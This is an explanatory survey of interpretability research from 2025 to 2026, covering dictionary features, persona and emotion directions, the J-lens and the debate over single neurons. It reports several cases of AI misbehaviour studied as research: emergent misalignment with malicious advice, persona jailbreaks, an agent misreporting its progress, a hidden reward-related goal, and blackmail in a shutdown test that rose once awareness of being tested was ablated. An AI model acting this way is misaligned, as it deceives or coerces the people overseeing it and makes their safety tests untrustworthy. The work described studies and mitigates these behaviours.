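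Using dictionaries to discover concepts needs to be tested with its own comparisons. A pattern that belongs only to the text would still be useful to a social scientist but would mislead someone studying the network. This is a practical concern because even the random units used as baselines often have readable descriptions. Researchers who discover a concept in a dictionary therefore have to confirm it in another way, such as building a probe for it or changing it and observing the output. In a fair test of discovery, several models would have different hidden goals, and each team would get a trained dictionary, a partly random one or none, with everything else the same.

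## What features revealed about a model's character and reasoning, 2025 to 2026

The comparisons with probes and averages scored features on concepts listed in advance. From 2025, several groups used internal directions to explain why a model behaves as it does across many subjects. They studied how training a model on one bad habit leads to others, what keeps a chatbot in its usual role, and where a model holds the unspoken steps of its reasoning. Only the work on bad habits relied on a large trained dictionary. Most of the rest subtracted the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another.

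### From insecure code to bad conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security holes. The retrained model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They retrained models on these answers and tested each model on 44 prompts, counting responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on either kind of wrong answer, but not on correct answers, produced such responses on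 other subjects. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

Rewarding inaccurate answers during reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a sample answer. Wang and colleagues infer from this that broad misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

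Most of these results come from training on intentionally incorrect data generated by a model. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on flawed answers written by people, fewer than 1% of its answers counted as misaligned, excluding versions of the model that had become incoherent.

### A dictionary before and after training

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units on activations from its middle layer. They ran the original and retrained models on the 44 prompts and measured how much each unit's average activation had increased after retraining.

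This method is closely related to the difference in means. When we subtract one average rebuilt activation from the other, the autoencoder's fixed vector cancels:

mean(x̂ after) − mean(x̂ before) = Δ_1 d_1 + Δ_2 d_2 + … + Δ_k d_k

Here Δ_i is the change in unit i's average activation and d_i is its direction. A plain difference in means gives the left side as one unlabelled vector, plus whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. The dictionary splits that vector into parts that researchers can label and test separately.

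Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 units whose activations had increased most and steered the original GPT-4o with each of them. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The strongest unit was most active on speech by morally questionable characters in the training text. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), especially those that tell the model to adopt a persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" unit. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm.

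Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The increase in this direction's activation also separated all the misaligned models in that comparison from all the aligned ones.

The other units had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona unit led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm units did cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a unit for sarcasm in fiction, and they gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. But no single unit's effects matched the mix of bad behaviour in any retrained model. The researchers suggest that explaining how the units interact may require studying circuits.

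### Why a whole character might change

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes the wrong answers in the new data more likely, which lowers the training loss, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 0.1% on a malicious character, who writes insecure code 90% of the time, and 99.9% on a helpful one, who does so 1% of the time. If each training example updated these weights by Bayes' rule, which real training does not follow, the malicious character's weight would rise to 8% after one insecure example and 89% after two. By the same calculation, undoing the effect of 6,000 insecure examples would take almost 12,000 secure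 ones.

The actual reversal was much faster. The researchers took a model trained on the 6,000 insecure examples and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. These results fit the idea that a general character changed along with the specific skill. They do not show that other kinds of misalignment would be as easy to remove.

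Some of the best support for the persona account comes from the models' written reasoning, which does not depend on the dictionary's labels. The o3-mini models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes described themselves as "AntiGPT" or as having a "bad boy persona". They mentioned such alternative personas on many more prompts than models rewarded for correct answers did.

The toxic persona unit also gave an early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training data, the unit's activation had already risen when 5% of the data was incorrect, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. The activation was also higher in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but other tests confirmed that it had become more deceptive.

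The researchers had chosen this unit using a problem they already knew about, so its warning was weaker evidence that units can reveal unknown problems. As a harder test, they ranked units using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona unit and three sarcasm units were still among the top 100. Someone reading those labels might have become suspicious, but would still have needed to test the model's behaviour to find out which of the 100 units mattered.

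### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Later in 2025, Chen and others described a general method for finding *persona vectors*, directions that correspond to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically produces two sets of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The persona vector is the difference in means between the two sets. Researchers can use it to steer the model, monitor the trait or counter an unwanted change after training. Later work created two vectors for each of the five standard dimensions of human personality and combined them to control several traits at once.

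*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to describe a chatbot's usual character. The researchers prompted three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles each, including consultant, jester and ghost. They collected 1,200 answers for each role, removed those that did not fit it, and averaged the activations for the rest.

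They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction had fantastical or bohemian characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The model's default character, the Assistant, lay close to the evaluator and consultant end. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 for each pair of models. The next directions were less alike across models and harder to label.

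Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation for the default character minus the average for all the roles. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim another identity. For example, when Qwen was told to act as an economist, it said it came from São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time.

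The models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. A model's position after playing a role correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it then answered harmful questions. The role itself also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

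To keep a model near its default character, the researchers used *activation capping*:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant direction scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum reading. If τ is 4 and the reading is 1, the formula adds 3v to raise the reading to 4, but it leaves a reading of 6 unchanged. Capping activations in eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

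The axis seems to build on characters the model learned before its assistant training. Lu and colleagues steered Gemma and Llama models that had no assistant training towards the Assistant end of the axis, and the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This fits the explanation of emergent misalignment in which later training selects among characters that already exist.

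### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) applied the averaging method to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

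The resulting directions responded to situations as well as emotional words. In one prompt, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, activation along the "terrified" direction rose in later layers.

To test whether the directions affected choices, the researchers asked Sonnet to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity a chess-style Elo score. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated positively with these scores (r = 0.71), and activation along the "hostile" direction correlated negatively (r = −0.74). The researchers then steered the model along each direction as it processed the names of half the activities. The blissful direction raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the hostile direction lowered them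 by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would now choose it 77% of the time with blissful steering and 15% with hostile steering. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering along a direction closely followed that direction's original correlation with the scores (r = 0.85).

The labels came from stories about other characters, so this was a good test of whether they predicted the Assistant's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion directions also affect blackmail, reward hacking (exploiting errors in how a task is scored) and sycophancy.

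The researchers found no persistent emotional state of the Assistant. The directions mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, whether it belonged to the user, a third person or the Assistant. A probe trained to detect a character's lasting emotion did well on test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. The model could still use attention to retrieve an earlier emotion when needed. The researchers use the term "functional emotions" and stress that their results do not imply subjective experience.

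### Reading the words a model might say

An attribution graph can reveal an unstated step, such as Texas in the question about Dallas, but it requires a transcoder and covers one prompt at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a less demanding method, the Jacobian lens, or *J-lens*. It describes an activation by listing the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

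A Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much each entry of an output changes when each entry of an input changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at position t in that layer, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at that position or a later one. They averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. A Jacobian from one prompt would mix the general tendency to say a word with the way the model uses the concept in that text. The average isolates the general tendency.

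To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by J_ℓ and convert the result to a score for each token, using the model's own output weights W_U:

scores = W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The function norm rescales the vector. Each token has its own direction, which is one row of W_U J_ℓ. The researchers therefore get directions labeled with tokens from the model's vocabulary, without training a dictionary or writing descriptions of its units.

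They used these directions to replace one concept with another. In a simplified example, "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has the direction (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 2). Swapping the spider and ant values gives (1, 5, 2) and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When directions overlap, the method corrects for this before swapping.

Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6. They repeated the test on 50 questions that required an unstated step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

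The swap might have worked because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6". To check this, the researchers swapped intermediate concepts and final answers at different depths. Swaps of intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swaps of final answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This supports the claim that the model first identifies the animal, then uses it to find the number of legs. As in the earlier work on rhymes, replacing a planned word also changed the words leading up to it.

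### Evidence for a limited shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings with *global workspace theory*, the theory that many specialised processes in the human brain work separately, while a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. They asked whether the concepts that a model can put into words play a similar role. They define an activation's *J-space* component as the part that can be rebuilt from a few J-lens directions, usually 25 at most.

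If information is widely shared, one change should affect many tasks. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed accordingly. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the evidence for sharing is stronger for some concepts than others.

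Not every task used this information. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet could name its language, name an author who wrote in that language, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the first answer to French and the second from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Sonnet still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar on eight passages. This evidence is among the most informative in the paper because the definition of the J-lens does not explain why the same swap should affect one task and not another.

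The J-space component was also small, accounting for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. When Sonnet read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the top 25 J-lens readings at any point, even counting across layers. With related words, almost the whole category appeared, including words Sonnet had not read yet, so the limit depends on whether one counts words or ideas.

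To test the importance of the J-space as a whole, the researchers ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token position, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero when the ablation covered the most layers. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Performance on mathematical problems fell less if the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

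The researchers also found that later parts of the network amplify J-lens directions more strongly than other directions. This is weaker evidence for a workspace, because a direction with a large average effect on the output probably also has a large effect on the layers in between.

On the workspace account, a model reasons with concepts it is disposed to mention, so teaching it to mention different concepts should change its reasoning. To test this prediction, the researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the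 untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test of honesty, a similar ablation reversed less of the improvement.

The J-lens only names concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. The lens also does not show how concepts relate to one another, and some of its readings make no sense to people. The researchers do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space and cannot predict which tasks will use it.

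### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Safety researchers sometimes put a model in an invented situation where it could misbehave. In one such test, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read the emails, but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. In 71% of the runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

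Gurnee and colleagues then ablated the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to artificial situations. Sonnet identified the test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 (about 7%). Its good behaviour in the original test therefore depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. In most of these runs it still refused, often because it considered blackmail wrong.

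Removing so many directions may have affected other judgments, such as whether the emails were genuine, so the 7% is not an estimate of what Sonnet would do in a real company.

The J-lens also revealed signs of a hidden goal in the model that four teams had audited in 2025. It detected the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even to neutral questions such as a multiplication problem, but never in a comparison model. However, the researchers already knew which words to look for.

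### A workspace and conscious experience

The workspace findings concern what the model can report and use in its reasoning. Philosophers call this *access consciousness* and distinguish it from subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether access consciousness implies subjective experience. They also point out several differences between the model and the brain, including the model's lack of feedback loops while it processes a single token. Some theories of consciousness require such loops or a biological body.

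Ablating part of the J-space made Sonnet describe its own processing in more mechanical language, with fewer words for experience. But it had the same effect on Sonnet's descriptions of other people, such as someone opening a letter after years of silence. This suggests that the model uses the J-space to write about anyone's experience, so the result does not show that Sonnet is reporting an experience of its own.

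Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, commented on the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They did so after several exchanges with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, while the paper reporting them was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which explains the method and reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result does not show whether subjective experience is present or absent.

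### Which findings needed a dictionary

The table lists the method behind each finding.

| Finding | Method | Causal test | Was a trained dictionary necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bad training strengthens a general bad character | Compare dictionary units before and after training | Steering with the units causes or suppresses misalignment | Useful for finding and separating the parts, but not for finding a direction that works |
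| Character traits have directions | Difference in means for each trait | Steering strengthens or suppresses the trait | No |
| Distance from the Assistant affects harmful behaviour | Average for the default character minus the average for other roles | Capping reduces harmful answers by nearly 60% | No |
| Emotion concepts affect choices | Average for each emotion minus the average for all | Steering changes Elo scores by +212 or −303 | No |
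| Unstated concepts take part in reasoning | J-lens | Swapping a concept changes the answer in up to 70% of trials | No, but it needs a direction for every word |
| Recognising a test affects behaviour | J-lens directions for 28 words and fragments | Ablation raises blackmail from 0 to 13 of 180 runs | No |

Researchers could find a direction even for emergent misalignment without a dictionary. Wang and colleagues describe parallel work by Soligo and others, who took the difference between a model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made an aligned model misbehave, and ablating it made several misaligned models behave better. The same method also produced directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

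The dictionary was more useful for suggesting an explanation. It connected the change in GPT-4o to villains and sarcasm in ordinary text, which nobody had specified in advance. A difference in means requires someone to choose two sets of examples to compare, and that choice already contains much of the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues say the dictionary let them progress faster than simpler methods did, though they give no measured comparison. They also acknowledge that their case was fairly easy, since they knew about the bad behaviour and could reproduce it reliably.

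The J-lens doesn't fit neatly into either group. Like a dictionary, it offers many labelled directions and can reveal a concept nobody was looking for. But its directions are based on effects on the model's output, and it leaves most of the activation unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to check some of their conclusions. In some layers, the dictionary units that aligned best with the J-space were amplified more than the J-lens directions, which suggests that a dictionary could improve on the lens.

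### Human traits in the labels

Names such as "toxic persona" and "terrified" may suggest more than the experiments found. People associate a persona with lasting motives and an emotion with a feeling that continues for a while, but a direction that raises the probability of certain answers need not have either property. Even labels for simple concepts can be wrong, as when the "coffee" unit responded to "coffin", and labels for character traits are much harder to check.

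A word in the J-lens shows only that the activation makes the model more likely to say that word. When researchers asked Sonnet to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, the concept appeared in the J-lens anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before assistant training. The word could reflect annoyance at having failed, but Gurnee and colleagues call their interpretation speculative and acknowledge that "damn" might be a response to the instruction instead.

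Labels can also influence which directions researchers study. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranked dictionary units by how much their activations changed, then selected some by hand, giving priority to descriptions such as harmful content, manipulation or mockery. This is a sensible way to shorten a long list, but because it favors units that resemble a bad character, finding mostly such units in the selection is weak evidence that the training mainly changed the model's character.

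One useful way to test a human description is to check what else would be true if it were right. The persona explanation predicted that retrained models might adopt other identities, and some did so in their written reasoning. The emotion labels predicted Sonnet's choices between activities, but a search for a lasting emotional state found none. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position relative to the Assistant depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the usual name for movement away from the Assistant, "persona drift", suggests that the model gradually slips out of character.

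## The return to single neurons, October and November 2026

Researchers built dictionaries because they believed that a network's neurons responded to mixtures of unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. He had helped spread the belief as a co-author of the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, which gave the example of a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. He now proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern networks have one main job that a person can describe. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to separate the mixtures.

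Cammarata works at Goodfire, which describes itself as a research company that uses interpretability to understand and design AI systems. Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. It stands to gain if people believe that networks are readable. The essay had not been peer-reviewed. Goodfire published a technical companion on its own website in November, and two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached partly similar conclusions in posts on Anthropic's alignment blog.

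### From cats and cars to V shapes

Cammarata had seen the images that activate the cat and car neuron hundreds of times. When he finally spent a few seconds looking for what they might have in common, he concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face comes to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

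These further cases are the best support for the new reading, because nobody would expect a "cats and cars" neuron to respond to pool tables. They would be stronger evidence if someone had predicted them before looking. The 2020 account also listed cat legs, which a V shape explains less obviously. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. He also describes more than a hundred neurons in the same network that each detect a pose across dogs, cars and other objects.

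Cammarata also rejects the second piece of evidence in *Zoom In*, a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its information over neurons for dogs. He now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

However, a layer of this network can represent properties that no single neuron isolates, even when some of its neurons have clear descriptions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set known from single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret.

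### A retrained image network

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that others had developed to help deep layers learn. He kept the size and the training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He thinks flaws in the original architecture had made the late layers overflow, and weak tools had made them look even harder to interpret.

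This is more informative than a new interpretation of one neuron. If the network had mixed unrelated things because it had too few neurons, the mixing should have remained while the number of neurons stayed the same. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, he found neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, where the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Under the superposition hypothesis, we would instead expect the smaller networks to have more neurons that mix unrelated things.

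But the toy models of 2022 also dropped features that were too common or too unimportant to be worth the interference. An image classifier that merges kinds of car may be doing something similar. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to be most valuable in language models, which have to store many rare facts, so the InceptionV1 result doesn't settle the question for those models.

### Recursive generalization

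If neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, something else must explain why so many look like them. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that detects one thing extends during training to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two meanings that seem unrelated.

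The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on. He had not yet watched neurons develop over training, which has since become easier. He has now retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. Step by step, they came to respond to things related to what they already responded to.

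Recursive generalization predicts that a neuron will next come to detect something similar to what it already detects, while superposition predicts something that rarely occurs at the same time, whether or not it is similar. Researchers can therefore use training histories to distinguish the two accounts, provided they decide beforehand what counts as similar. Almost any two things can be connected by some chain of small steps, so finding a chain afterwards is weak evidence for recursive generalization.

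Some apparent mixtures turn out to be simpler. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of base64 and some Bengali. The decoded strings contained "pr", and so did the Bengali words when he worked out what they were. The third base64 feature in the one-layer model of 2023 was a similar case.

Even if researchers know how a neuron came to have several meanings, they can't tell from its activation alone which one is present. A neuron that is active for both "iy" and "do it yourself" is as ambiguous as it would be if the network had combined them by chance. But the history makes the neuron easier to describe and its other meanings easier to guess. Cammarata recommends treating such a neuron as having a few grouped meanings.

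### Gated neurons and their poles

The neurons in many recent language models work differently from the ones described so far. Each takes two readings of the vector x that enters the layer, one called the *gate* and the other the *in* or *up* value. It multiplies them after applying a function called SiLU to the gate:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are lists of learned weights and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, but it is slightly negative in between, with a minimum of about −0.28. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed output vector. The table shows four cases.

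| Gate | Up value | SiLU of the gate | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

A *pole* is one sign of the neuron's activation. The neuron adds w to the stream at the positive pole and −w at the negative pole, so the two can have quite different effects. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for examining such neurons, separates all four combinations of signs, because these sometimes have quite different functions. The first and last rows of the table are two ways of reaching the same pole. The activation in the last row is usually much weaker, because SiLU never falls below −0.28.

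Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He says other models, including some with trillions of parameters, gave similar results.

Counting poles makes neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons would, because a neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and many of those could still have two jobs in total.

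### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata compares these figures with an OpenAI project he started in 2023, which judged about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two percentages are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and measure different things.

OpenAI's 2023 project used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of 307,200 neurons, then scored how well each explanation accounted for the neuron's activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that more than 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Even within that project, the share of neurons that counted as explained depended heavily on the measure. A neuron could also fail because GPT-4 had described it badly. OpenAI's researchers noted that GPT-4's explanations were worse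 than people's and that it did not understand many of the interesting neurons.

The 2026 audit tested instead whether a pole has one main job. A description can correctly identify a neuron's main job and still predict its activations poorly if it leaves out the exceptions or how strongly the neuron responds.

To remove one of the differences, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern tools. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. The sampling error for that figure is usually no more than 4 percentage points. Most of the rise from 1.7% therefore happened without any change of model. But the new result used both better tools and a different standard of success, and it doesn't show how much each contributed. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 method could separate the two effects.

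The older project also found that its method worked worse on larger models, while Cammarata says that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Either could be true, depending on the tools. The conflict is another reason to be careful about trends in interpretability, since researchers are partly measuring the quality of their explanations.

### What counts as one job

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the work might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

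Cammarata acknowledges much of this in a note to the essay. The percentages depend on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count separately, and on how far one looks into weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Among strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small. On how to define one thing, he writes, "I don't think much in interpretability hangs on that question", because he thinks it matters more why things share a neuron.

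This is reasonable for someone studying how networks learn. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to use the neuron, because a broad enough description will cover almost anything. A very detailed description can be too narrow. According to Cammarata, one neuron tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. This could be exactly right, or it could fit only the few texts someone has read.

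Two tests would help decide such cases. The first is whether the description predicts the neuron's activity on new text, including text chosen to make the prediction fail. The second is whether later parts of the network respond in the same way to, for example, a V shape from a cat and a V shape from a car. If they do, the V shape is the better description. If they always combine the neuron with others to determine which of the two is present, the network itself distinguishes them.

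### Removing the weakest activations

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), applies versions of both tests to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. In such a model, each MLP layer is divided into many blocks called experts, and only a few of them run on any one token.

The researchers first tested how many activations the model needs. In each layer and for each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations but raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A rise from 2 to 2.058, for instance, would lower the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token from about 13.5% to 12.8%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activation was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

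This result counts against one form of superposition, in which patterns of many weak activations carry the information the network uses. If the network relied on such patterns extensively, removing nearly all the weak activations should have done much more damage. The result also makes the disagreement over weak activations less important for ordinary text, because the model mostly works without them.

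However, an average can hide large effects on rare text. The average loss would rise by the same amount if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the loss on the other 1% rose by 5.8, which would make the correct token about 330 times less probable. Nothing suggests that the damage was distributed like this, but the average loss cannot justify ignoring weak activations when the aim is to rule out a behaviour that depends on an unusual trigger.

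inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, keeping the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Yet the number needed for each token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The post also notes that Goodfire's sparsity figures all come from one model, in which the researchers left the *shared expert*, a block that runs on every token, untouched.

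All these shares are well above 7.8%, so the companion study's model seems to be a favourable case. Even there, 320 neurons in every layer add up to several thousand for a single token. That number matters more than the share to a person trying to explain what the model did, though the share is relevant to whether neurons are a sparse description.

Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the units of sparse autoencoders, and used this to build a method for tracing circuits through neurons. Their result, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, agrees with Goodfire's evidence on sparsity and has been better reviewed. Their claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a small set of neurons can account for an output even if some of them are hard to describe.

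### From meanings to modes

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They therefore focus on how many different roles a neuron has in the network's computation, and only secondarily on how similar the texts that activate it are.

Each time a neuron is strongly active, they trace which earlier neurons caused the activation and which later neurons used the result. They call this a *subcircuit* and group similar subcircuits into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the others, and the rest had a few. For example, one neuron mainly concerned Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes.

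This is a better criterion than whether a person can think of a common theme, because it depends on how the network uses the neuron. Someone still has to decide how different two subcircuits must be to count as separate modes, and a coarser grouping will produce fewer modes.

A neuron with several modes also has to be interpreted together with other neurons. Suppose the Colorado neuron also responds to tornadoes, and a later neuron should respond to tornadoes but not to Colorado. The later neuron could add the Colorado neuron's activation to a weather neuron's and respond only if the total exceeds 3. If each activation is 2 when present, the total exceeds 3 only when both neurons are active. The meaning then depends on the combination, so someone watching only the Colorado neuron would miss it.

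Nanda's broader concern is that, because of such combinations, researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that takes part in a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A network with 300,000 neurons has about 45 billion pairs, and a list of what each neuron means on its own does not cover what the pairs do.

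### Predicting a neuron from its description

The companion study also tests descriptions written by AI agents that run experiments on the neurons. In the first test, another model read a description and judged whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. This comparison is easy for a neuron that responds to something specific, such as Colorado, because a random passage is unlikely to be about it. Misleading passages like those in AxBench would be a harder test.

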